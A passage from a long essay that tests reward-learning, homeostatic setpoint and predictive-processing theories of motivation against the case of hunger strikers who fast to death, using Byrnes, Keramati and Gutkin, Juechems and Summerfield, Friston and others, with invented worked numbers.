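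That moves the problem back a step, because the reaction to the thought might fade as well. But in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that some of these learning mechanisms are updated only part of the time. In his example, one of them learns while a person attends to what he sees, but while he imagines or remembers something, it still produces a response without learning. If imagined approval works like this, the striker cannot learn from being alone in his cell that Liam no longer cares. This pause in learning would protect him in much the same way as the internal model of a caregiver's approval that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave their agents. Byrnes proposes the rule for vision, though, and extending it to imagined approval is a guess.

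Byrnes uses approval reward to explain pride. When people picture themselves doing something, they tend to picture how it would look to others, which gives them a weak form of the reward that actual praise would bring. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing. He also thinks it makes people more likely to regard a desire as their own if their group admires it. In a group that admires reading and looks down on solitary walks, for example, someone who goes for a walk instead of reading will blame his restlessness. A hunger striker whose friends admire endurance would similarly see the wish to hold out as his own, and his hunger as something that happens to him.

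Still, the striker could eat in secret and let his comrades go on admiring him. Byrnes discusses this sort of deception in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty, and could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But as Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so the plan feels bad now, however well it would work later. Byrnes grants that Alex might go ahead anyway if he had strong enough reasons. Similarly, the striker imagines Liam seeing him reach for the plate, even when the real Liam cannot. This might also explain why he does not simply eat while daydreaming about freedom and loyalty. He would find it difficult to enjoy Liam's imagined admiration as he ate.

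The admirer can be imaginary. In a comment under the same post, Byrnes writes that his self-image might come partly from admiring Jesus or a cartoon character, and that he might take pride in acting as he imagines they would want. The cartoon character is the clearer example, because a Christian may expect Jesus to reward him. The imagined admirer could also be someone who has died. Some of the later Maze strikers, for instance, may have measured themselves against Sands, who was dead and could not tell them to stop. A reader of Byrnes's post warned that nothing corrects an imagined admirer whose standards drift away from what is good.

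None of this settles whether pride is strong enough. With the invented numbers used earlier (1 for an ordinary day, −1 for a day of fasting, and γ at 0.99), each day on strike had to bring extra reward worth about three ordinary days. That calculation left out shame. If giving in brought shame that lowered the striker's reward by 0.75 a day for the rest of his life, living on would be worth about 25 instead of 100. With pride worth 1.5 a day, 66 days of fasting would be worth about 24, which is nearly the same. With these numbers, adding shame cuts the pride needed by about half.

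Shame may not last for decades, since people can often escape it by finding new friends. A prisoner on a wing full of comrades can't easily do that, but he could avoid shame if his family asked for treatment after he lost consciousness, because he would not have given in.

### Why such rewards might have evolved

Biologists have several explanations for how a tendency to help others could spread. According to kin selection theory, a gene that makes people help their relatives can spread if r × b > c, where c is what the helper loses, b is what the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so the relative has to gain more than twice what the helper loses. Helping unrelated people can benefit the helper if they return the favour, or if others hear about it and want the helper as a friend or ally. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission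 and Cultural Evolution* adds that approval and disapproval worked as reinforcement and punishment from early in human history. People who responded to them would have picked up their group's customs faster.

Byrnes argues that a special reward for approval is useful because people are not very good at planning. A perfectly rational person would not need one, because he could work out when he needed friends and act accordingly. But people who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they know the risks, and someone who had to calculate the benefit of every kindness would similarly often not bother. Wanting approval for its own sake could therefore help people on average, even though they sometimes want it when it is useless to them.

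An innate drive for approval might sometimes be harmful. Innate circuits respond to rough signs and make mistakes. Byrnes's spider detector also reacts to centipedes, and people feel sorry for teddy bears. Natural selection would have favoured a drive for approval if it helped most people in most situations, such as sharing food or standing guard, even if it occasionally led to a death. The same drive could then make a man in a modern prison starve himself for comrades who are not his relatives. It would also have to overcome an evolved fear of dying, and few of the protesting prisoners in the Maze starved themselves. These arguments make an innate reward for approval plausible, but they would apply almost as well to a brain that quickly learned how useful approval is.

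### Is approval rewarding from birth?

Byrnes concludes that admiration itself must produce primary reward, mainly because of how learning works. He believes that people soon stop wanting something for its own sake if reward no longer follows it. Yet they want admiration all their lives, usually without thinking about what it will get them.

This does not follow if admiration keeps leading to other good things. From infancy on, people who approve of us also feed us, help us and hire us, which could maintain a learned reward for a lifetime. The argument also depends on how quickly learned rewards fade, and Parkinson's work with rats suggests they can last for a while without support.

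Brain scans of adults could not easily show whether social rewards are innate. If praise activates the same areas as food, then praise is rewarding, but that response could be learned, since money should activate those areas too and nobody is born wanting money. Stronger evidence would be that infants respond to approval as a reward before they could have learned what it leads to, or that cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem turn signs of another person's pleasure into reward. Byrnes suggests looking for innate face detectors and then studying the cells they send signals to, one group after another. He guesses that the "another human" signal is in a region at the front of the hypothalamus, but he has no specific location for the cells that class people as friends or enemies.

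The experiments Byrnes cites are on rats. Márquez and colleagues (2015) found that rats in a T-shaped maze chose the arm that helped another rat, and Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats freed other rats from restraints, but only those they felt friendly towards. Byrnes says that both results could be explained without his circuit. Perhaps a contented rat squeaks in a certain way, and other rats find the squeak rewarding. That would still be an innate social reward, but it would not explain how a man can feel proud when he is alone in a cell.

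The innate basis of social behaviour could be something other than approval. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms for learning norms, following them and punishing violators, and discusses whether the motivation to follow norms is itself basic. If it is, a hunger striker could refuse food because the prisoners have agreed to refuse it, without imagining anyone's reaction. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list theories based on reinforcement learning, prediction error, shared intentions and specialised adaptations. Byrnes, by contrast, derives norm-following from approval reward, so his account needs no separate mechanism for it.

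### Is it all status-seeking?

A more cynical theory, also based on social reward, is that people generally choose whatever will bring them the most prestige in future. On this theory, if they sincerely believe they have nobler motives, it is because self-deception helps them win prestige. Byrnes connects the theory with the writers Kevin Simler, Robin Hanson, Wei Dai and Aella in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026).

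Sands's election gives the theory some support, because it brought him prestige while he was alive, and the later strikers could see how people honoured him. But a man who wanted prestige would also want to live to use it, and the courier may gain none by staying silent.

Byrnes agrees that people want prestige and that this motive is sometimes very important. In 2025 he treated the rest of the disagreement as minor, since the two theories predict more or less the same behaviour. A year later, in the comments on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, he distinguished them more sharply. He thinks some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. He says this self-image comes from a lifetime of approval, but that acting on it is not a plan to get more approval.

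Byrnes's evidence is mostly introspective. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. This looks like a concern for status, but it happens even when the other person would hardly mind the lie. He is also willing to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is confident he is right. He concludes that he mainly cares about being honest and correct. Defenders of the status theory can answer that he is deceiving himself, but they could say this about anyone who reported a different motive, which makes their theory hard to test.

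A better test would be a courier whose captors have already convinced her friends that she talked. Silence can no longer protect her reputation, and talking could save her life. If she still stays silent, she is not planning to gain prestige, though she may be proud of her silence or want her friends to be safe. Such people have probably existed, but they would be hard to find because the records would list them as traitors.

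### How long pride can last

Byrnes is not sure that pride can last indefinitely without real approval. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he presents both sides as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says pride may be enough for a while, but in the long run people need to experience actual approval and actually getting caught. He adds that people's behavior deteriorates when they lack social contact or have unchecked power over others. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew held great power for 30 years and "stayed pretty sane and humble". They leave the question there, and Byrnes concludes that some pride-based motives can do without the threat of getting caught, but only under certain conditions.

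The pessimist suspects that the problem is fundamental to how such reactions work. Gut reactions that keep changing with experience can drift away from what they originally responded to, while fixed ones gradually lose their original meaning as the person's understanding of the world changes. If a striker's reaction to the thought of Liam stays fixed while he is alone, it would be protected from extinction but could eventually become out of date. This hardly matters over 66 days, but it could matter for the mathematician, who has to keep going for thirty years.

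The mathematician may have come to her pride by a different route. Byrnes gives the example of Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may have taken up wine because people he admired loved it. Or he may have loved the taste first, come to admire other wine lovers for that reason, and then felt proud of being someone they would admire. Byrnes thinks people innately dislike confusion and delight in understanding things, and that this can lead to pride in the same way as Bob's love of the taste. Every small insight would then give the mathematician some reward of her own, even if nobody reads her work. A hunger striker gets no such pleasure from going hungry. He probably learned to admire endurance from people he looked up to, so years of isolation should weaken his pride sooner than hers.

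## How goals could work as setpoints that compete with hunger

When a thirsty person drinks, she closes the gap between the state her body is in and the state it needs to be in, and then she stops. Some psychologists and neuroscientists think that people pursue a career, a clear conscience or a political cause in much the same way. On this view, a hunger striker fasts because eating would leave him further from the state he wants to be in, even if he doesn't get enough pride or praise to make up for the food he refuses.

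### The reward paradox

Nature gives an animal no signal of how much reward an outcome is worth, a problem that Juechems and Summerfield call the reward paradox. They accept that, for needs such as hunger and fatigue, evolution has equipped animals with circuits that turn certain sensations into reward. But a hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. A modeller can treat an empty stomach as part of the learner's surroundings and let the reward for food depend on it. It is harder to treat a moral conviction that way. The vegetarian is a mild version of the hunger striker, since an idea leads her to turn down food that her body could use.

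They also object that reward in the standard theory disappears as soon as the agent has learned from it, whereas real gains accumulate. A meal stays in the body as energy, wages stay in the bank, and what a person already has affects what she wants next. They therefore suggest that the brain tracks both its current state and a desired state, and that reward is movement from the current state towards the desired one.

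### Keramati and Gutkin's model of bodily needs

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out the mathematics of this idea for bodily needs. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose, water or temperature, is one dimension of a space, and each has a setpoint, its ideal level. The animal's total distance from its setpoints is

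distance = (gap₁^q + gap₂^q + …)^(1/p)

where each gap is the difference between the current level and the setpoint, and the exponents p and q determine how the gaps combine. Reward is the reduction in distance:

reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose p is 2 and q is 4. An animal that is 4 units short of water and otherwise comfortable has a distance of √256, or 16. If it drinks one unit, the distance falls to √81, or 9, so the reward is 7. But if the animal is also 4 units short of food, the same drink reduces the distance from about 22.6 to about 18.4, and the reward is only 4.3. One strong need makes satisfying another less rewarding, as long as q > p > 1. This agrees with experiments in which hungry animals lose interest in sex. Keramati and Gutkin add that people don't play chess on an empty stomach, but hunger strikers seem to pursue an abstract goal for weeks despite their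 hunger.

In this model, an animal that collects as much reward as possible also stays as close as possible to its setpoints. Call the starting distance D₀ and the later distances D₁, D₂ and so on, ending at the setpoint. With the discount factor γ, the total reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so if γ is less than 1, it gets the most reward by keeping the discounted sum of its later distances small. Staying close to the setpoint may involve moving away from it for a while. In one experiment, animals repeatedly received a cue followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. They learned to warm up in response to the cue, and when no alcohol followed one day, they became too warm.

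Theories of this kind dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, then lost support, partly because animals will work for saccharin, which has no food value. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much something will reduce the distance to the setpoint, and that saccharin makes this estimate too high. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth, but never learned to peck one that sent the same water straight to the stomach. If political goals work in the same way, an act could be rewarding because it feels like progress towards freedom, even if it doesn't bring freedom closer.

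However, the model describes animals that stay alive. In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its setpoint and could move one unit in either direction at each step. In a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the setpoint. Each step outwards brought a negative reward, so the agent learned to turn back long before it reached a fatal state, whereas a hunger striker doesn't turn back. Keramati and Gutkin concede that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young, and that their theory doesn't yet cover social rewards, for which they know of no bodily setpoint.

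### Hunger against integrity

Juechems and Summerfield extend the model by proposing that people learn new dimensions, such as financial stability, professional status and moral worth. In their example, a student choosing a career would never finish planning if she compared the total reward of every possible future. They think she more likely settles on becoming a lawyer and then chooses actions that bring her closer to that goal, such as applying to law school or staying in tonight to study. If they are right, premise 2 of the objection is false, because not all reward comes from bodily needs.

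Suppose a prisoner on hunger strike has only two setpoints, one for hunger and one for integrity. Fasting leaves a hunger gap of h and no integrity gap, while eating leaves an integrity gap of m and no hunger gap. Because only one gap remains in each case, his total distance from the setpoints equals that gap if p and q are equal. If p and q differ, both distances change, but the larger gap still gives the larger distance. He therefore fasts as long as h is smaller than m, and eats once h exceeds m.

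Suppose m is 8 and his hunger is 3 today and will be 4 tomorrow if he keeps fasting. Another day of fasting then brings a reward of −1 and eating brings −5, so he fasts. Loyalty brings him no positive reward in this calculation, because he already has his integrity and is only trying not to lose it. This account therefore has an advantage over theories in which each day of the strike has to bring enough pride or praise to outweigh the misery.

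For him to fast to the death, m must exceed every value that h reaches. If h measures felt hunger, which seems to ease after the first few days, a man who gets through the first week should find it easier to continue. But Keramati and Gutkin define the gap by the state of the body, and a starving body moves further from its setpoint every day. On that definition, m must be larger than the gap at the point of death.

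A real hunger striker is also cold, weak and separated from his family, so his choice depends on the exponents. Suppose that fasting leaves him with three gaps of 6, while eating would close all three but leave an integrity gap of 8, and so a distance of 8. If both exponents are 1, fasting has a distance of 18 and he eats. If both are 2, the distance is 10.4 and he still eats. If both are 4, it is 7.9 and he keeps fasting. The largest single gap dominates more as the exponents rise. Someone whose brain combined needs in this way could endure many moderate miseries for one commitment that outweighed each of them separately.

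High exponents also make compromise attractive. If h and m are both 8 and half rations would leave both gaps at 4, then with exponents of 2 the compromise has a distance of only 5.7. A striker would therefore be expected to readily accept half rations, unless the first bite would destroy his integrity completely. Many vows are completely broken by a single violation, and a fast to the death presumably has to work the same way.

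The model also needs a rule for what happens when the agent dies. If death counts as closing every gap, dying would be rewarding for anyone with even a minor unmet need. Keramati and Gutkin's proof doesn't help, because it only covers paths that end at the setpoint. A modeller could count a dead body as permanently far from all its setpoints. A far-sighted striker would then compare this gap with the loss of integrity he would live with if he ate. If he expects to forgive himself after a few years, m has to be even larger.

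Nothing in the model determines m, so a modeller can choose it to fit whatever Sands did, just as they could with the reward for Irish freedom. The formula also adds a shortage of glucose to a shortage of moral worth without specifying a common unit, and doubling m has the same effect as doubling the weight of integrity. The model would be more informative if researchers could estimate m from some other behaviour. For instance, they could estimate it from how much each prisoner endured in the earlier protest over prison clothes, then check whether the prisoners with the highest m were the ones who volunteered to starve.

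### Lions, elephants and money

Juechems and Summerfield's most direct evidence is a 2019 experiment by Juechems and other colleagues. Participants started with an empty virtual zoo and, on each turn, chose between offers of different numbers of lions and elephants. Their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned two units. To do well, they had to keep the numbers roughly even.

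People gave about equal weight to the size of the offers and to the imbalance in their zoo. In brain scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked how much a choice evened out the two numbers, regardless of the total number of animals. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which is further back and higher up, tracked how uneven the numbers were. The brain seems to measure gaps like this one and register when they shrink.

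However, both animals had only monetary value. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge this limit and call the evidence preliminary. It would be hard to tell from the choices whether participants had two separate needs or one, because somebody who cared only about money would also have evened out the numbers.

Other studies that Juechems and Summerfield cite avoid part of this problem. In one, people made a series of separate gambles, and activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, tracked their total winnings even though they had no reason to keep count. In another, gambles paid out only if the player's winnings reached a certain threshold, and activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex tracked that threshold. So the brain seems able to follow progress towards an arbitrary target that a researcher has just set. But none of these studies tested a learned goal against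 a bodily need, which is the conflict the hunger striker faces.

The striker also seeks nearly the opposite of balance. Juechems and Summerfield think people ultimately try to keep all their goals in equilibrium, which they compare to wellbeing. He lets his health, warmth and family life run down to protect one thing. The model allows for this if m is large enough, but the finding that people even out lions and elephants gives us no reason to expect that m is ever that large.

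### What happens after someone adopts a goal

A man on a 66-day fast misses about two hundred meals, and at each one he could compare the distances again and give in. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, suggest that people mostly don't reopen such comparisons. In their account, people weigh pros and cons carefully when selecting a goal, but once they are pursuing it, they mainly value progress towards it. Each bit of progress releases some dopamine and reinforces whatever the person just did. This is why someone can play solitaire for hours without ever deciding it was a good use of an afternoon, and why people choose a film carefully but seldom walk out of a bad one.

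In this framework, hunger makes a person more likely to select eating as his next goal but doesn't force him to eat, and he can ignore it while he is pursuing another goal. O'Reilly and colleagues mention reports of people who died after playing video games for several days without a break. Most of the Maze hunger strikers similarly kept going, although they had seen Sands die and so had the chance to weigh the consequences in advance.

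But a hunger strike may last too long for this explanation. O'Reilly and colleagues think that an active goal lasts for hours or perhaps a few days, and that people have to break up anything more distant into nearer goals. A striker would therefore have to choose many times to keep fasting, and each time the real harm to him should count against it. (In their example, packing for a trip may feel easy once a person is absorbed in it, but she still puts it off the next time.) They also expect people who make no progress to try a new plan before they give up the goal. The striker's plan is the fast, which is killing him, so when the government doesn't move, we would expect him to look for another way to win the five demands.

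The mathematician fits much better. She can treat each lemma as a goal for the week and keep changing her methods for thirty years without abandoning the conjecture.

*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) argues that goals affect every part of the learning rule, including what the learner perceives, which actions she considers and what she finds rewarding. It begins with a scene from Roald Dahl's *Matilda*, in which a headmistress punishes a boy for stealing a slice of chocolate cake by making him eat a whole one. He soon feels sick, but when the other children start cheering for him, his goal changes and he finishes the cake with new energy.

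Some of their evidence concerns perception. In one brain-imaging study, people imagined using various objects either to anchor a boat or to start a fire. Activity in several areas of the cortex reflected how useful an object was for the current goal more than it reflected what the object was. Other evidence concerns action. In a computer task, people had to reach either of two equally distant targets as fast as possible. After they had set off, a disruption moved them closer to the target they hadn't chosen. Switching would have been quicker, but they usually stuck to their original target.

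A striker might likewise see a plate of pie and beans as the prison's attempt to break him, and not seriously consider eating it. Molinaro and Collins define reward as a signal of how well someone is doing at her current goal, so a pang of hunger could even be rewarding if it signals that the striker is keeping to his fast. Still, someone who sticks to the wrong target in a computer task loses only a few seconds, far less than a hunger striker risks. And a goal evidently doesn't remove all of food's appeal, since Sands still found the pie inviting two weeks into his fast.

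### What sets the setpoints

The setpoints for food and water are presumably innate, but nobody is born with a setpoint for becoming a lawyer. In standard reinforcement learning, people choose goals for the reward they expect from them. This explanation would be circular for Juechems and Summerfield, because they define reward as progress towards a goal. They admit they do not know how people compute their goals, but they offer a few suggestions.

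One possibility is that people reason from ends to means. A person needs food, so she needs money, so she needs a job, and so on to goals that seem to have little to do with food. This could explain the lawyer's goal. But a goal that exists only to serve a need should lose its appeal when it starts to defeat that need, so the need for food shouldn't lead anyone to starve himself. A need for company or respect is a more promising starting point, but the striker would still have to keep his goal after it had begun to deprive him of everything else. He could do that if the means had become an end in itself, as Rigoli thinks conditioned rewards can, but then learning would have set the setpoint.

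Social influence is another suggestion. Molinaro and Collins review research on "goal contagion", which is much like the imitation that Rigoli describes. People are more likely to adopt goals from members of their own group, even if the members share only the colour of their T-shirts, and from people whose preferences resemble their own. Contagion can help explain which cause a man adopts. It doesn't explain the size of m, because people adopt new goals from advertisers all the time and hardly anyone would die for them.

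Molinaro and Collins treat choosing a goal like any other decision, in which people rely on experience, expected gains and the example of others. They acknowledge that this makes the theory circular, since goals determine reward and reward then determines goals, but they think the same feedback may occur in real life. A student who sets out to solve a problem finds solving it rewarding, which makes her more likely to choose a similar problem next time, and with enough repetition she may become a mathematician. They suggest that habits and addictions grow in a similar way.

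This defence is reasonable, because a loop that unfolds over time is not a logical fallacy. But the loop has to start somewhere, and it could strengthen almost any goal. O'Reilly and colleagues think it starts with rewards that evolution has hard-wired, and that every goal, however abstract, must ultimately rest on them. Their examples include curiosity, order, impressing other people, love of one's own group and hatred of outsiders. If they are right, the setpoint theory describes how a person turns such rewards into a lasting aim, so it isn't really a rival to the theory of innate social rewards. The size of m then depends largely on how strong these rewards are in that person.

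Juechems and Summerfield suspect that people set their goals partly arbitrarily, and that the rest has to do with identity and the sense of self. Identity seems relevant to the Maze, where the prisoners were fighting over whether they were political prisoners or ordinary criminals. To a man who thought of himself as a soldier, a prison uniform could have been a daily insult, which would help explain why he cared so much about clothes. But to explain the strike this way, we would need to know how central the cause was to each man's idea of himself before he stopped eating. Otherwise, saying that the cause was part of who he was only restates that he wouldn't give it up.

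## How prediction-error theories explain a hunger strike

In predictive processing, a setpoint is a kind of prediction. A person who needs food predicts that he is fed, and a person devoted to a cause predicts that he is loyal to it. People act to make such predictions come true, but a hunger striker makes both and cannot fulfill both. Defenders of the theory reject premise 4 of the objection because they think he holds the prediction about his loyalty with more confidence, and so acts on that one. If they are right, the theory can explain his strike without a reward big enough to make up for the meals he misses.

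### Turning a desire into a prediction

People usually explain why a woman drinks a glass of water by saying that she wants to quench her thirst and believes that water will do it. As Sun and Firestone explain in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), predictive processing replaces this desire and belief with a single state, a prediction. The woman predicts that she is drinking, senses that she isn't, and removes the mismatch by drinking.

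Her brain predicts what she would feel if her hand were already lifting the glass. This prediction sets off reflexes that contract her muscles until her arm reaches the predicted position. The brain has to give very low precision to the signals that her arm is still at rest. Otherwise it would correct the prediction instead of moving her arm. *The Problems with Prediction* extends the account to longer actions, such as a walk to the cafeteria, which a person carries out by predicting what she will see, hear and touch on the way.

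Taken literally, this implies that the woman should experience drinking before she picks up the glass, since many defenders of the theory think that people perceive whatever their brain currently predicts. In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), the philosopher Colin Klein calls this consequence absurd and credits the point to Wolfgang Schwartz. Andy Clark, a philosopher who defends predictive processing, treats a desire as a prediction of what a person would sense if she acted, according to Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024). That avoids implying that she hallucinates the drink, but it also makes the prediction look more like an ordinary desire.

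A hunger striker has less to do than the thirsty woman, because he only has to keep his hand still. But hunger should make him predict the taste of food, and that prediction would move his hand to the plate unless another prediction prevented it.

### The dark room

An agent that only tries to keep its prediction errors small could go into a dark, silent, empty room and correctly predict darkness and silence every time. People don't spend their lives in such rooms, and most would find even a few hours in one very boring. This objection is called the dark room problem. Klein traces it to David Mumford, who compared perfect prediction to Nirvana in 1992 but didn't mean it as an objection.

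Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss it in a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist is Karl Friston, who developed the theory behind active inference. He replies that an observation is surprising only relative to a model of the world. In information theory,

surprise = −ln(probability that the model gives the observation)

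If a cave animal's model assigns darkness a probability of 0.99, the animal's surprise in a dark room is only 0.01. A person whose model assigns darkness a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6, however uniform the darkness is, and should leave. Friston and colleagues point out that some animals are adapted to caves. In 2013 Friston put the reply more simply: "we do not expect to occupy dark rooms".

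*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* adds that most agents would be very surprised to be locked in a dark room. But a prisoner ten years into his sentence is not surprised to wake up in a cell. If the cell were bad only because it was improbable, he should have become content as he learned to expect it, yet he may well still want to get out.

Hunger raises the same difficulty. Klein argues that the theory doesn't explain why hunger would make someone leave a dark room, because "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". Someone lying in the dark can foresee that he will get hungrier and then die, and every pang will confirm his forecast. This simple version of the theory easily explains a hunger strike, since the striker's hunger and death arrive as he expected, but it makes ordinary eating hard to explain.

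Defenders of prediction-error theories explain ordinary eating by distinguishing what a person forecasts from what his body expects. On the account in *The Problems with Prediction*, the brain predicts the bodily states that go with being well fed, and any departure from them is an error, which the person feels as hunger and can remove by eating. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), say that the body can keep expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine. So a man can know that he will be hungry tomorrow while some lower level of his brain keeps predicting that he won't be. This gives people a reason to eat, but it makes a hunger striker's refusal to eat puzzling again.

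### Predictions that evidence cannot change

A thirsty woman could also get rid of her error by changing the prediction. She could simply predict that she will not drink after all, which might be easier than finding water. The theory therefore seems to need some predictions that nothing can revise. Sun and Firestone consider "I drink water when I'm thirsty" as a candidate, and use Klein's work to argue against it. People go without drinking when they learn that the water is unsafe, when they keep a religious fast, or when they stage a hunger strike, and they seem to do it by revising exactly this prediction. (The Maze strikers kept drinking, so in their case the prediction would be "I eat when I'm hungry".)

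A defender could add exceptions, so that the prediction reads "I eat when I'm hungry, unless the food is poisoned, or I'm fasting, or …". Sun and Firestone see two problems with this. If nothing can revise the prediction, it is unclear how the exceptions got into it, since nobody is born knowing about fasts. And after enough additions, the prediction merely describes what people do and no longer explains it. (They also suspect that predictions about oneself could account for any behaviour whatsoever, as the linguist Noam Chomsky complained of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's appeals to self-reinforcement.)

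Junker and colleagues discuss another argument from Klein, about how such a prediction could change. In Bayesian learning, people revise their beliefs in proportion to the evidence. A long thirst without a drink is evidence against "I drink when I'm thirsty", so a Bayesian learner who could revise this prediction might stop making it just when she most needed water. If nothing could revise it, she would go on drinking after she learned that the water was contaminated. Klein thinks desires solve the problem, because the woman can learn that the water is bad and stop wanting it without changing her other beliefs.

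After fifty days without food, a striker has plenty of evidence that he does not eat when hungry. If his brain learned this, an empty stomach would no longer produce a prediction error and food would no longer tempt him. Sands's diary suggests that this did not happen to him, at least in the first 17 days. His pangs faded, but he was still glad when the guards took the pie away. His brain seems to have kept expecting food, but something else outweighed that expectation.

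### More confidence in the fast than in the next meal

Van de Cruys and colleagues answer Sun and Firestone in roughly this way. They argue that no prediction always takes priority, and that in a hunger striker or a martyr, social or ideological expectations have temporarily gained higher precision than bodily ones. The striker still predicts that he will be fed, but the social or ideological expectations outweigh this prediction.

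Some invented numbers make the claim more exact. Let the error from breaking a prediction be

weighted error = precision × mismatch²

Fasting violates the prediction "I am fed" by 3 units. If this prediction has a precision of 1, the weighted error, which is the precision times the squared error, is 9. Eating violates the prediction "I keep the fast" by 1 unit, and if that prediction has a precision of 4, the weighted error is 4. Eating leaves the smaller error, so the prisoner eats. If the precision of "I keep the fast" were 12 instead, eating would produce a weighted error of 12, and he would fast even though he was just as hungry.

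As he wastes away, his body moves further from its expected state. When the mismatch reaches 4 units, fasting produces an error of 16, and a precision of 12 is no longer enough to sustain the fast. His confidence in the fast has to grow with the square of the mismatch.

He could also hold out because his brain gave less precision to his hunger. If "I am fed" has a precision of 0.4 instead of 1, fasting with a mismatch of 3 produces an error of only 3.6, so he fasts even with his original precision of 4. Junker and colleagues describe a dieter who both has great confidence in the policy of following her diet and lowers the precision of the tastes that go with rich food.

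Van de Cruys and colleagues cite placebos as evidence that confidence can affect low-level bodily processes. People who confidently expect pain relief feel less pain, and the effect extends to responses in the spinal cord. Its size changes when experimenters manipulate people's confidence. These experiments make it more plausible that a conviction could make someone feel less hungry. But a hunger striker has to carry on while feeling worse, whereas a placebo works by making people feel better.

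The calculation is close to the one in the setpoint model, with precision in place of the weight on integrity. A modeller can choose a precision of 12 after the fact as easily as he could choose the earlier m. But precision is the inverse of variance, so unlike the weight, it also implies how far the striker expects his conduct to stray from his vow. A precision of 4 means he expects to stray by about 0.5 units, and a precision of 12 means about 0.29. So if high precision keeps him fasting, he should also be fairly sure that he will go on fasting. This explanation does not fit well with a striker who refuses breakfast even though he thinks he will probably give in.

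### What could raise the precision

Van de Cruys and colleagues say that the body's basic predictions have high precision from birth. They suggest that other predictions can gain precision from repetition, from other people, or from success in reducing error.

If repetition strengthens a prediction, a hunger striker should strongly expect to eat. A man of 27 has eaten nearly 30,000 meals, and on the first morning of his strike he has not yet refused any. The earlier protest over prison clothes would have reinforced a broader prediction, such as "I don't give in to the prison", but most of the men who took part in it never joined the hunger strike. Once he is fasting, each refused meal is further evidence that he refuses meals, so his confidence in that prediction could grow along with his need for food.

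Repetition would also make people want whatever happens to them most often, so a prisoner who learned this way would come to prefer his uniform. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations by Sajid and others (2021) in which an agent learns to prefer the outcomes it observes most often. When it met obstacles more often than its goal, it came to seek out the obstacles. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, notices that it has eaten spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it enjoys spaghetti, and eats it for the rest of its life.

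*The Problems with Prediction* considers a similar case from Gershman and Daw, who ask whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be so improbable. It suggests that she would take the money because her deeper expectation of keeping herself fed overrides her expectation of staying poor. This may well be right about the lottery, but it makes the hunger striker harder to explain, because some other expectation would have to override his deeper expectation of keeping himself fed.

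Other people are a better source for the striker's prediction. Van de Cruys and colleagues note that people take over goals and expectations from parents and peers, and the boy in Belfast would have grown up among neighbours who expected loyalty from him. But during the strike, his comrades expect him to hold out, while the guards may expect him to break and his mother may be counting on him to start eating again. To continue, he has to give more precision to what his comrades expect. If he does so because he admires them or wants their respect, the explanation relies on the kind of motive it was supposed to replace.

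Success is the least promising explanation for a hunger striker's commitment. Van de Cruys and colleagues think that people take up a goal more readily when they are reducing error faster than they expected. This fits the mathematician when a lemma works out sooner than she had hoped. It may also help a striker through his first week, because the discomfort tends to peak on the second or third day and he may then find the fast easier than he feared. After that, his body moves further from its expected state every week. Van de Cruys and colleagues also warn that people who expect too much are quickly disappointed and lose confidence. In their example, a girl who sees herself as a maths whiz finds out she is not that good and stops predicting that she will excel.

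By this reasoning, Sands's death should have weakened the other strikers' confidence that fasting would win the five demands, yet 19 of the 23 men began fasting after he died. Perhaps the prediction that mattered was "I keep the fast" rather than "we will win". A striker could confirm that prediction by refusing each meal, even if the government disappointed his hopes of victory every day. Similarly, the mathematician's thirty years of failure are evidence against the prediction that she will find a proof, but not against the prediction that she is someone who works on this problem.

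Even so, we can't tell from any of this whether the precision will be 4 or 12. Junker and colleagues warn against assuming that a person simply raises it when he needs to. They argue that this would rely on desire without acknowledging it, and would explain the agent by placing another agent inside him. Klein (2020), in a comment titled *Predictive Processing*, makes the more general point that a theory can describe a phenomenon with great mathematical exactness without identifying the mechanism that produces it.

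### Predicting one's own survival

A hunger striker is harder to explain with the free-energy principle, Friston's more general claim that all living things keep themselves in existence by minimizing surprise. (Free energy here is an upper bound on surprise that an organism can calculate, though it can't calculate surprise itself.) In the 2012 conversation, Friston sums up the principle as "avoid surprises and you will last longer". Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, say that the highest level of an agent's model contains the belief "I exist". If so, a man who fasts to death is acting against his most basic prediction.

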